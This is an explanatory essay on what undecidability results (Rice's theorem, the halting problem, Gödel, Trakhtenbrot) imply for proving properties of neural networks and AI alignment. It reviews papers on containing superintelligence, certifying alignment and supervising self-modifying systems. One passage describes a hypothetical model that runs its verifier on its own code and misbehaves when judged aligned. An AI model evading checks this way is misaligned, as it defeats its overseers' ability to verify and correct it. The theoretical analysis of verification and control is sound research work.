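# Can General Theorems About Learned Systems Be Proved, Given Universal Computation?

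## The question and the concepts it needs

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data or reward instead of from rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models are examples. Nearly all current learned systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training. Since nobody wrote the rules, nobody can tell from the design what such a system will do with a new input. Researchers can test it on samples or study its inner workings. They can also try to prove something about it, which is harder, but a proof can cover every input at once. But learned systems are computer programs, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer, for all programs, even quite simple questions about what they do. The open question is how much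 can still be proved, and whether any of it would hold for kinds of system that nobody has built yet.

### The 2022 exchange

The question came up in November 2022, in an online discussion among AI safety researchers. Jessica Rumbelow, who works on interpretability (the study of why a trained model gives the outputs it gives), had argued for what she called model-agnostic methods. These treat the model as a black box, needing no access to its internal state and assuming nothing about its architecture, the general plan of its parts. The model could be a deep neural network, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), a set of water-filled pipes or a person with a sheet of instructions. All such methods work by perturbation, which means changing the input and observing the output. To find out why an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", a researcher alters one patch of the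 photograph at a time, records how much the score for "dog" changes, and maps the changes onto the picture.

Her reason was that AI architectures might change. Most interpretability research studies current networks, and she asked whether that work would still be useful if the first dangerous general AI had a different design. She guessed that adapting existing methods would be non-trivial, even if the new design were another feed-forward network trained by gradient descent (the standard procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error). She also thought a shift large enough to break the methods was at least somewhat likely, though she was quite uncertain. Based on these two guesses, she called the case for funding model-agnostic work moderately strong.

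One participant disagreed, and thought that researchers should study architectures in the order in which they become dangerous, which puts the present ones first. *Why I’m not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* raises a different objection. "Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a network. The paper argues that the main hurdle is understanding any system at all that produces advanced language, because nobody knows how to write such a program by hand, and that a second system should then be much easier to understand, as a second alien mind would be after the first. This may well be true of research effort, but it does not help with proofs, since experience with one architecture does not make a theorem about it apply to another.

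John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the vocabulary. He said a method need not be black-box to carry over to a new architecture, and he expected alignment to need exactly those methods that look inside a system and still generalise. A participant doubted this, because anyone who looks inside must expect to find something specific there, and that expectation ties the method to a kind of model. The present question starts from the participant's next point, that one can view any model or agent as a Turing machine without loss of generality ("assuming determinism", a footnote added), but people seldom do so because it is very hard to state anything useful about so general a model. The participant asked which model Wentworth would use to state useful theorems that capture both current deep learning and, with high probability, the paradigm after it.

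### Turing machines and what they compute

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each cell is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's state and the contents of the cell under the head. It specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters a halting state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. This simple machine can run any algorithm that a modern computer can, given enough time.

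A rule table is finite, so one can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing used this to construct a universal machine *U*. Given the written rule table ⟨*M*⟩ of any machine *M* and an input *x*, *U* gives the same output as *M* does on *x*, and runs forever if *M* does. Universal computation is this ability of one fixed machine to imitate all the others. An ordinary laptop has it, apart from the limit on its memory.

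The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove it, because "procedure" in this sense has no formal definition. The evidence is that the rival definitions of computability at the time, including one by the logician Alonzo Church, all define the same class of functions.

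We hardly need the thesis for a neural network, because the network already runs on a digital computer as a list of additions, multiplications and comparisons of numbers with finitely many digits, and a Turing machine can work through such a list. "Any agent" is a larger claim, because Rumbelow's black box could also hold a person. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023) replies that they show this to be impossible in practice, with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. This dispute doesn't affect theorems about trained software.

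The footnote on determinism matters more. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and history, as a Turing machine does as just described. A language model that picks its next word at random from a list of probabilities is not deterministic, unless the random draws count as part of its input. Dropping the assumption of determinism weakens the results, and for some of them one can calculate by how much.

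Most of the difficulty arises because a Turing machine need not halt. On some inputs it may run forever and produce no output. It therefore computes a partial function, which is a rule that assigns at most one output to each input.

### Behavioural and internal properties

For example, a small program could control a radiator valve. It reads the room temperature *t* in whole degrees Celsius and computes a score, *s* = 260 − 12*t*. It outputs *s* as the valve opening in per cent, replacing any score above 100 with 100 and any score below 0 with 0. At 20 degrees the score is 20, so the valve opens to 20 per cent. At 10 degrees the score is 140, so the program outputs 100. If the numbers 260 and 12 came from training on records of comfortable rooms, the program counts as a learned system, though a very small one.

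This program never outputs more than 100. That is a behavioural (also called extensional or semantic) property, because it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The program also multiplies, which is an internal property. Another program could store the eight answers for 14 to 21 degrees and give 100 below that range and 0 above it. It would compute the same function, and so share every behavioural property, without multiplying anything.

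A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, so without further assumptions it cannot distinguish these two programs. It also tests only the inputs that somebody tries. A participant in the 2022 discussion described an image classifier that recognises dolphins by the background colour when they are in the water and by their shape when they are not. Perturbing photographs taken at sea would reveal that the classifier uses the background, but might never reveal that it also uses shape. Somebody who had found the part of the network that responds to the sea pictures could try to verify formally when that part becomes active. If this succeeded, they would know something about all images.

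Whether a method is architecture-general, meaning that it applies to systems of different designs, is a separate question. Rumbelow's 2022 definition joined the two requirements, while Wentworth wanted to keep them apart. Her later work moves partly towards his position. In 2023 her company, Leap Labs, still promised minimal assumptions about architecture and "interpretability for next year's models". But the method in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reads a network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, and divides them into regions, each represented by one exemplar. *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a dictionary of 5,129 regions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Under the 2022 definition, this method is not model-agnostic. Rumbelow likes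 it because it is simple and "doesn't impose many assumptions". It shows which activations lie near each other under a chosen measure of distance. It could be applied to any design that represents its inputs as lists of numbers, so it is at least a candidate for the kind of tool Wentworth had in mind. It is unsettled how well the method captures what a network is doing, and Rumbelow calls her causal experiments with it interesting but by no means conclusive.

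### Decision procedures, single proofs and general theorems

A demand for theorems about learned systems can mean three different things, and the remark about Turing machines does not rule out all of them. The valve program is enough to show the difference. Let *P* be the property of never giving an output above 100.

- A **decision procedure** for *P* is an algorithm *D* that takes any program *M* whatever, always halts, and answers "yes" exactly when *M* has *P*.
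- A **single proof** establishes *P* for one given program.
- A **general theorem** has the form: for every program *M*, if *M* meets condition *C*, then *M* has *P*.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has *P*. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

Even so, three lines are enough to prove that the valve program never outputs more than 100. If the score is above 100, the output is 100. If the score is below 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the output is the score itself, which is at most 100. The proof covers every possible temperature, including those that no test would try.

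The proof used only the program's last step, not the numbers 260 and 12 or the formula for the score. It therefore also proves that every program whose last step replaces any result above 100 by 100 has the property *P*. The earlier steps could be a network with a trillion weights, a design invented in 2040, or an arbitrary Turing machine. If they run forever, the program gives no output, so no output exceeds 100. This general theorem covers infinitely many systems of every architecture, all of them in the class for which no decision procedure exists.

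The impossibility of *D* does not carry over to individual programs. Since *D* does not exist, every candidate algorithm fails on some program, but different candidates may fail on different programs. No single program makes every candidate fail, because one of the two algorithms "always answer yes" and "always answer no" is right about it. The difficulty is knowing which one, and a proof settles that.

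Undecidability does limit proofs about single programs, though. If a system of axioms proves only true statements and a computer can check its proofs, then for some programs it can prove neither that the program has *P* nor that it lacks *P*. Otherwise, one could decide *P* by going through all possible proofs in order until a proof of one or the other turned up, and no decision procedure exists. (If the axioms are strong enough to describe a finite run, all of these programs do in fact stay at or below 100, because a complete record of one run with a higher output would prove that a program lacks *P*.) Undecidability gives no reason to think that a particular trained network is one of these programs.

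General theorems have a different limitation. Any general theorem with a checkable condition and a conclusion of this kind must miss some systems that have the property. For example, a program that always outputs 7 has the property *P*, but the theorem leaves it out because it does not end in the capping step. If an algorithm could check *C* for every program, and exactly the programs with *P* met *C*, then checking *C* would decide *P*, which no algorithm can do. Engineers can often avoid this problem by building a system to meet the condition, for example by adding a last step that caps the output.

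### The trade-off

The theorem about capped outputs covers every architecture there will ever be, and it is nearly useless for heating a room. It applies just as well to a program that opens the valve fully in July. The complaint in the 2022 discussion was that very general models behave like this throughout, and part of that complaint is a matter of logic. Write Th(*K*) for the set of properties that all members of a class *K* share. If a wider class *L* contains *K*, then whatever holds of every member of *L* holds of every member of *K*, so

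Th(*L*) ⊆ Th(*K*).

Widening the class can remove shared properties from the list but cannot add any. When the class includes all Turing machines, the only behavioural property they share is the trivial one of computing some computable partial function.

The formula leaves open how much is lost at each step and whether the loss matters. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, describe a case where the loss is severe. They discuss the performance guarantees of Bayesian learning theory, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by probability, and give negative results indicating that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data. In their case the range of data is too wide, while in the 2022 discussion it was the range of systems. Other cases may be milder. A property that holds of today's networks might also hold of networks of any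 design, but researchers would have to check each property separately.

The condition *C* can concern how a system works inside, as with the capping step; how it came about, for instance by gradient descent; or what it achieves, such as reaching a wide range of goals nearly as often as possible. The next architecture may not meet a condition on construction or training. A condition on achievement looks safer, since people adopt new designs because they perform well, but it is harder to verify. Every further assumption may also be false of the system that somebody finally builds. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that many assumptions in theorems are boilerplate that can be relaxed without losing the main idea, but this has to be shown for each theorem. In these terms, the participant in 2022 asked him for a condition that present networks and their successors meet, together with a property worth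 proving.

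## Undecidability proofs and what they rule out

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem about behavioural properties, published in 1953, follows from Turing's older theorem about halting. Both proofs are short and show which assumptions the result depends on.

### The halting theorem

The halting problem calls for an algorithm that takes the rule table of any Turing machine *M* and any input *x*, always stops, and answers correctly whether *M* halts on *x*. Suppose somebody had such an algorithm, *H*. They could then build a machine *Z* that takes a rule table ⟨*M*⟩ as its input and works as follows:

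1. *Z* uses *H* to find out whether *M* halts when its input is its own rule table, ⟨*M*⟩.
2. If the answer is "yes", *Z* goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", *Z* stops.

*Z* can take its own rule table, ⟨*Z*⟩, as input. If *Z* halts on ⟨*Z*⟩, then *H* outputs "yes" and *Z* loops forever. If *Z* does not halt on ⟨*Z*⟩, then *H* outputs "no" and *Z* halts. Both cases are contradictory, so *H* cannot exist.

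Running *M* cannot replace *H*. If *M* halts, an observer will eventually see it halt, but if *M* is still running after a year, it might halt later or run forever.

### Rice's theorem, step by step

Rice's theorem covers every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Its proof turns a decision procedure for such a property into one for halting. Let *P* again be the property of never giving an output above 100, and suppose that *D* decides *P* for every program. To find out whether a machine *M* halts on an input *x*, write a new program *N* with these instructions:

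1. Take any input *y* and put it aside.
2. Run *M* on *x*.
3. If that run ends, output 101.

If *M* halts on *x*, then *N* outputs 101 for every input, so it lacks *P*. If *M* runs forever on *x*, then *N* never reaches its last line and outputs nothing, so it has *P*. An algorithm can write *N* from *M* and *x* without running it. Applying *D* to *N* would therefore decide whether *M* halts on *x*. No algorithm can decide that for every *M* and *x*, so *D* does not exist.

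For other properties, only the last line changes. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the last line becomes "run *B* on *y* and give its output", where *B* is some program that lacks the property. If the silent program lacks the property, as with "gives an output for every input", *B* is instead a program that has it, and the two answers swap meanings.

A participant in an online discussion about AI safety gave an example that looks more like ordinary software. The program is supposed to add two whole numbers, *a* and *b*. It first runs a built-in Turing machine *T* for *a* steps. If *T* halts within those steps, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. The program is therefore correct for all inputs if and only if *T* never halts. If *T* halts at step one million, the program gives wrong sums only when *a* is one million or more.

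This program always halts, because it runs *T* for at most *a* steps. The problem therefore remains even for programs that halt on every input, as long as the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

### What the theorem needs

Rice's theorem depends on four conditions:

- The procedure has to deal with every program.
- The programs have unlimited memory and time.
- The property is behavioural, and some programs have it while others lack it.
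- The procedure must always give an answer, and the answer must always be right.

Without any one of them, a decision may become possible, though sometimes at a high price.

Many internal properties are easy to decide. We can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them in its rule table, and whether it halts within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. But some internal properties are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever reach its last line. For any machine *M* and input, we can write a program *N* that simulates *M* on that input and reaches its last line exactly when *M* halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

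Two methods are still available if we don't need an exact answer for every program. The first is a search that runs the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps, and so on. It will eventually find every violation of *P*, meaning any output above 100, but if there are none it runs forever. The second is a checker that can return "don't know", for example about every program that does not end with the capping step. Verification researchers call a checker sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. This checker is sound but incomplete. How much the incompleteness matters depends on how many useful programs the checker fails to approve, and engineers can often rewrite a program until it passes.

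Researchers in program analysis usually drop the requirement that a procedure handle every program. In another online discussion, a specialist in programming-language semantics described Rice's theorem as a regular obstacle in the field, and strongly disagreed with the claim that undecidability never comes up in practice. Specialists get round the theorem by designing algorithms, and even entire programming languages, in which the undecidable cases cannot occur. A language might allow only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before the loop starts, so that every program in it halts. For software that should never stop, such as a server, other rules can ensure that each request gets a response after finitely many steps.

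A restricted language guarantees only what its rules were designed to guarantee. The addition program needs just one loop, which runs *a* times, so the halting language can express it. All such programs halt, but no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it adds correctly.

The remaining assumption is unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of bits, *m*, counting everything that can affect its next step, so it has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, then after 2^*m* steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for such a computer is therefore decidable, by running it for 2^*m* steps and checking whether it has halted. But each additional bit doubles the number of steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo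 and colleagues, 2024) gives 2^80 steps, roughly a one followed by 24 zeros, as an example of a tractable limit. It contrasts this with 2^1,000,000 steps, a number with more than 300,000 digits, for a memory of one megabit (about 125 kilobytes).

Melo and colleagues also argue that checking a computer always requires a much bigger one, which in turn requires a still bigger one to check it. The checker does need much more time, but it can simulate the machine and count its steps using little more than twice the machine's memory. Exhaustive search is also a last resort, for programs nobody knows anything about, and the proof about the valve program needed no search.

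### Harm and containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting theorem to AI in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define a superintelligence as a programmable machine that receives the state of the world as input and acts on the world according to its program's output. It is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict harm, and they prove that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. Their proof uses a program built like *N*. Given any Turing machine and input, the program runs the machine on that input in isolation and then calls a routine that harms humans, so it causes harm exactly if the machine halts.

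So far this is a result about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can imitate a universal Turing machine, that the state of the world can contain any input for that machine, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They also reject formal verification, the usual way around such results. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not do its job under such restrictions.

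The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem and raises two objections. The first is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones and have verified that an operating system was correctly implemented. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The second is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, even one that surpasses people at every task they routinely face.

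The appeal to particular programs is not enough by itself. A fixed program could read a Turing machine and its input from the state of the world, run the machine on that input, and do harm once it halts. No algorithm can tell, for every state of the world, whether this program will do harm. CSER therefore also needs the objection about subroutines, but that objection is getting harder to rely on in practice, since AI agents that write and run code execute programs that nobody chose in advance. Engineers can still put a time limit on every run, and it is decidable whether a run ends within that limit.

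The definition of containment is also very strict, because it requires the controller to allow every harmless action. If the controller may block some harmless actions, control becomes easy in the setting of the proof, where harm is a labelled operation in a programming language. An engineer could delete that operation, or block it when a program calls it, without predicting whether anything halts. Real harm has no such label, and defining it is a serious difficulty, but the halting theorem has no bearing on that difficulty.

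Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, but conclude that even the best would have a small positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This limit applies to a procedure that must answer "yes" or "no" about every program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" need not make any errors, and a proof about one program has no error rate.

They also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. Here they state the theorem for any non-trivial property, omitting the condition that it be behavioural. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in a preprint, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox develops a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.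 This is plausible for intelligence if intelligence depends partly on speed or method, because those are internal properties. But a trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. The proof about harm, for example, reduces the halting problem to harm directly, without using Rice's theorem.

### Systems that are safe by construction

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), first released as a preprint in 2024, Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility and ask what engineers should build instead. They set aside the problem of defining good behaviour by assuming a judge, an algorithm that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge will accept all its outputs. They illustrate this with a model that contains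 a copy of the verifier, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned". The proof is an application of Rice's theorem, and they acknowledge that the article rephrases established results.

Their positive claim is that there is an infinite, enumerable set of provably aligned systems, meaning that a program can list its members. Engineers would start with a finite stock of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them in ways that preserve it. The claim is true but weak, since one can always list the programs that provably have a property by going through all possible proofs. Nothing ensures that the list contains a useful system, and it could include a program that gives the same harmless answer to everything.

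The filter they propose is more informative. The network computes an output and the judge checks it. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a fallback output that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always halts, whatever its architecture, provided the judge also always halts and every input has an acceptable fallback. The filter generalizes the capping step of the valve program. One of their examples is a classifier whose last step forces its confidence score into the range from 0 to 1. As they say, the main difficulty is now defining the judge.

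A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. But if somebody runs the model in an outer loop as an agent, the whole system may again fail to halt. In addition, the judge assessed outputs one at a time, and a series of acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to have a built-in limit after which it reaches a final state and stays there. They claim that guaranteed halting also makes alignment decidable.

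Guaranteed halting is not enough for this. The addition program halts on every input, but no algorithm can decide for every *T* whether it adds correctly. Input size must also be limited. Melo and colleagues assume such a limit in their main example, a feed-forward network with *L*-bit inputs, so the question can be decided by checking all 2^*L* inputs. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, *L* is 784, and the number of possible pictures has 237 digits.

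In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives another argument against the restriction to finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but argues that a system that modifies itself may move to another configuration, so the guarantee would have to hold for all finite configurations. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements such as "every object has this relation to some other object". Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order statements that are true in every finite structure, meaning every finite collection of objects with relations between them.

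The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a first-order statement describing a complete run, in which the steps come in order, the tape starts in the right condition, each step follows from the one before by the rule table, and the last state is a halting state. A finite structure that fits this description is a record of a finished run, so one exists if and only if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the statement "there is no such record" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all statements true in every finite structure would eventually list that one. One could then decide the halting problem by running the machine and the algorithm side by side until either the machine halted or the statement was listed.

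This theorem differs from Rice's, but the obstacle is no greater than for the property of staying at or below 100. In both cases a search finds every violation, but no algorithm can always confirm that there are none. Finiteness alone does not solve the problem, because finite structures without an upper limit on their size are as hard to survey as infinite ones. This matters for a claim about a design at every possible scale, but not for one machine with a known amount of memory. Even a claim about every scale can have an easy proof, since the capping step works with any amount of memory.

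### Two barriers to certification

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at the same time if the system it checks must behave well over an open-ended range of inputs. The first of the argument's two parts, the "semantic barrier", combines Rice's theorem, which applies to architectures able to carry out any computation, with a known result that verifying ordinary feed-forward networks is computationally hard. Agarwal notes that the undecidability claim does not cover deployed language models, because they take in a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision.

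The "statistical barrier" comes from the limits of testing rather than from Rice's theorem. A fast checker can test only finitely many inputs, and a bad system may agree with a good one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier with a single weight θ that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them. More generally, *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the limit for θ lies in the middle of that gap, a sound checker has to reject the aligned classifiers with θ in the lower half of the gap, a range at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide.

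The calculation is correct for black-box testing, where the checker has access only to inputs and outputs. A checker that can read the weight only has to compare θ with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, so the proof doesn't show that every fast verifier faces this barrier.

To accompany the theorems, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs, and applied interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that calculates guaranteed bounds layer by layer. The method certified areas of up to 49 per cent of the region but failed on areas of 64 per cent or more. For the full region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The experiment illustrates well how loose the bounds of one fast method become, but it cannot confirm a theorem about all such methods. The network was also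 only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in parts of the region, in which case it was correct not to certify the full region.

Agarwal describes the individual ingredients as well established and claims that their combination is new. In all four impossibility papers, the undecidability comes from Rice's theorem or an equally standard reduction of the halting problem. The papers add assumptions about AI, which are the part open to dispute.

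### One system in an open-ended world

The usual reply to such proofs is that engineers choose which programs to build. One rejoinder is that even a single chosen system has to behave well in every situation it may meet, and the number of situations has no limit. A claim about one AI would then be as unbounded as a claim about all programs.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the valve program showed, but the requirement to be proved can be impossible to meet. Suppose an AI must say correctly, for every program it is shown, whether the program halts. Each program has a right answer, but no system can give all of them, so nobody can prove that an AI does. The requirement becomes possible to meet if the AI may also reply "I don't know".

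Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem strengthens the rejoinder. He proved in 1931 that if a system of axioms is consistent, includes ordinary arithmetic and has proofs a computer can check, it can neither prove nor refute some statements. It also cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an AI may be safe even if the chosen axioms cannot prove that it is.

The undecidability of *P* already implied that such programs exist, and Gödel's theorem lets us write one down. Call the axioms *F*. The program goes through all proofs in *F*, one by one, and outputs 101 if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If *F* is consistent, the program never outputs anything, so it stays at or below 100. But *F* cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. So a given set of axioms can be too weak to prove a true claim about a single program without any input. Stronger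 axioms that include the assumption that *F* is consistent easily prove that this program stays at or below 100, but there is another program for which they cannot prove it.

CSER remarks in its reply that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The program that searches for a contradiction in *F* is an example of such a program. Programs that are merely very hard to predict are more common. For example, a program of a few lines can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and output 101 if it finds one. It will output 101 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and a trained network could well be one of them.

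*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further in applying Gödel and claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable and irreducible behaviour. This confuses what a system could do with what it does. A laptop could run the search for a contradiction in *F*, but its behaviour is easy to predict if it only runs the valve program.

The same issue arises when a program modifies itself over time. Gumbau Mezquita supposes that a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the successor will be safe whenever the present program is. Under some technical conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the step preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving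 that status. The preprint also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. A valve program could replace its scoring formula every night, forever, and always keep the capping step. Its behaviour would keep changing, but the same short proof would cover every version, even if the rule made other programs unsafe.

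Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, since a supervisor capable enough to audit it would be subject to the same theorems. But the supervisor can require the first system to prove that each proposed change is safe, rather than find proofs itself, and checking a finished proof is routine. It would then have to reject safe changes for which nobody has a proof.

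In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a preprint that cites both Agarwal and Alfonseca and colleagues, Großmann (2026) concedes that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate for general guarantees, because these must hold in rare and difficult cases too. However, a guarantee for one system has to hold for the worst input that system can receive, whereas Rice's theorem is about the worst system a verifier can receive, which engineers can choose not to build.

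A guarantee about an open-ended world also needs a mathematical description of that world. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees depend on the model being accurate enough. This objection is unrelated to undecidability and applies even to a system with a complete and correct proof.

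## How much computation neural networks can express, and how hard they are to verify

A Turing machine can imitate any trained network. The undecidability results would apply to networks as a class if, for every Turing machine, one could also construct a network that computes the same function. A class of systems with this property is called Turing-complete. Researchers have proved that several kinds of neural network are Turing-complete, but each proof assumes something that real networks lack, such as numbers with unlimited digits or unlimited room for text.

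### A tape in the digits of a number

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that such a network, with a fixed number of units and rational weights, can simulate any Turing machine. Because a Turing machine's tape has no fixed length and the list does, they encoded the tape's contents in the digits of the numbers.

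Cut the tape at the head into two stacks, each with its top next to the head. Moving the head one cell to the right then means taking the top symbol off the right-hand stack and putting it on the left-hand one. If the symbols are 0 and 1, we can write a stack as a number *q* in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Let σ be the function that replaces numbers below 0 by 0 and numbers above 1 by 1, much like the last step of the valve program. The network can now handle the stack with simple arithmetic:

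- To read the top symbol, it computes σ(4*q* − 2). For 55/64 this is σ(1.4375) = 1.
- To remove a top symbol *b*, it computes 4*q* − (2*b* + 1). This gives 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which is the stack 0, 1.
- To add a symbol *b*, it computes (*q* + 2*b* + 1)/4.

The digits 0 and 2 are unused. This leaves a gap between stacks with 0 on top (below 1/2) and stacks with 1 on top (at least 3/4), so σ always returns exactly 0 or 1.

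Each cell of the tape uses two binary digits. A number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has eight significant binary digits, so it can hold four cells. With any fixed precision, the network has finitely many states, so it is no longer Turing-complete.

### Transformers that write down their steps

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The model then outputs one new token, adds it to the text, and runs again. The tokens it generates before its answer are called its chain of thought.

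Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in *Attention is Turing-complete* (2021), which extends work from 2019, that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Their transformer generates one output per machine step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the head movement. It doesn't store the tape, so it has to work out what the cell under the head contains from these records. It first finds the head's position by averaging all movements so far, counting right as 1 and left as −1. After right, right, left, right, the average is 2/4, so the head is two cells to the right of its start. It then looks up the symbol most recently written to that cell. For this lookup, the proof needs hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight.

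The averages are fractions that get closer together as the run goes on. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, class the precision of this proof as unbounded because it assumes exact arithmetic. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, estimate that the number of digits the fractions need grows only with the logarithm of the run length.

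### A single pass is a shallow circuit

Without generated text, a transformer is much weaker. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that if a transformer's precision grows at most logarithmically with input length, everything it computes in one pass is in TC0. This is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of logic gates whose depth is fixed for all input lengths and whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Transformers fit in this class because they have a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all positions at once.

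TC0 circuits can multiply and sort numbers. Most complexity theorists expect that these circuits cannot decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, but nobody has proved this. A single pass through a neural network cannot compute every computable function, because it always ends after a number of steps known in advance.

Generating text lifts the limit, because each new token goes through all the layers and the result feeds into the next pass. Generating a thousand tokens makes the computation a thousand times as deep. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that a chain of thought whose length grows as a power of the input length lets transformers solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time.

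### What the newer constructions assume

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, whereas Pérez and colleagues need a different transformer for every Turing machine. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, with instructions such as "move the head of tape A left" or "if tape B shows 1, jump to instruction 7", and the transformer executes it in its chain of thought. Because this is universal computation in Turing's sense, no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether this transformer will ever finish its answer.

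Li and Wang keep both the precision and the number of weights fixed. They use a Post machine, which stores its symbols in a queue, reads from the front and writes at the back. A transformer's context window, the stretch of text it can attend to at once, behaves like this queue if old tokens drop out as new ones arrive. Each token holds a symbol and the machine's state, so the transformer only has to attend to the oldest and newest tokens. They prove that with a window of order *s*, where *s* is at least the input length, such transformers solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines solve with *s* cells of memory.

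The simulation is slow because the whole queue may have to cycle round for each machine step. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, use many queues to reduce the slowdown to order *s*^(6*k*/*K*), where *k* is the number of tapes and *K* is the number of layers times the number of attention heads per layer. With two tapes and *K* = 6,000, the exponent is 0.002, so that factor is at most 2 for any tape shorter than 2^500 cells.

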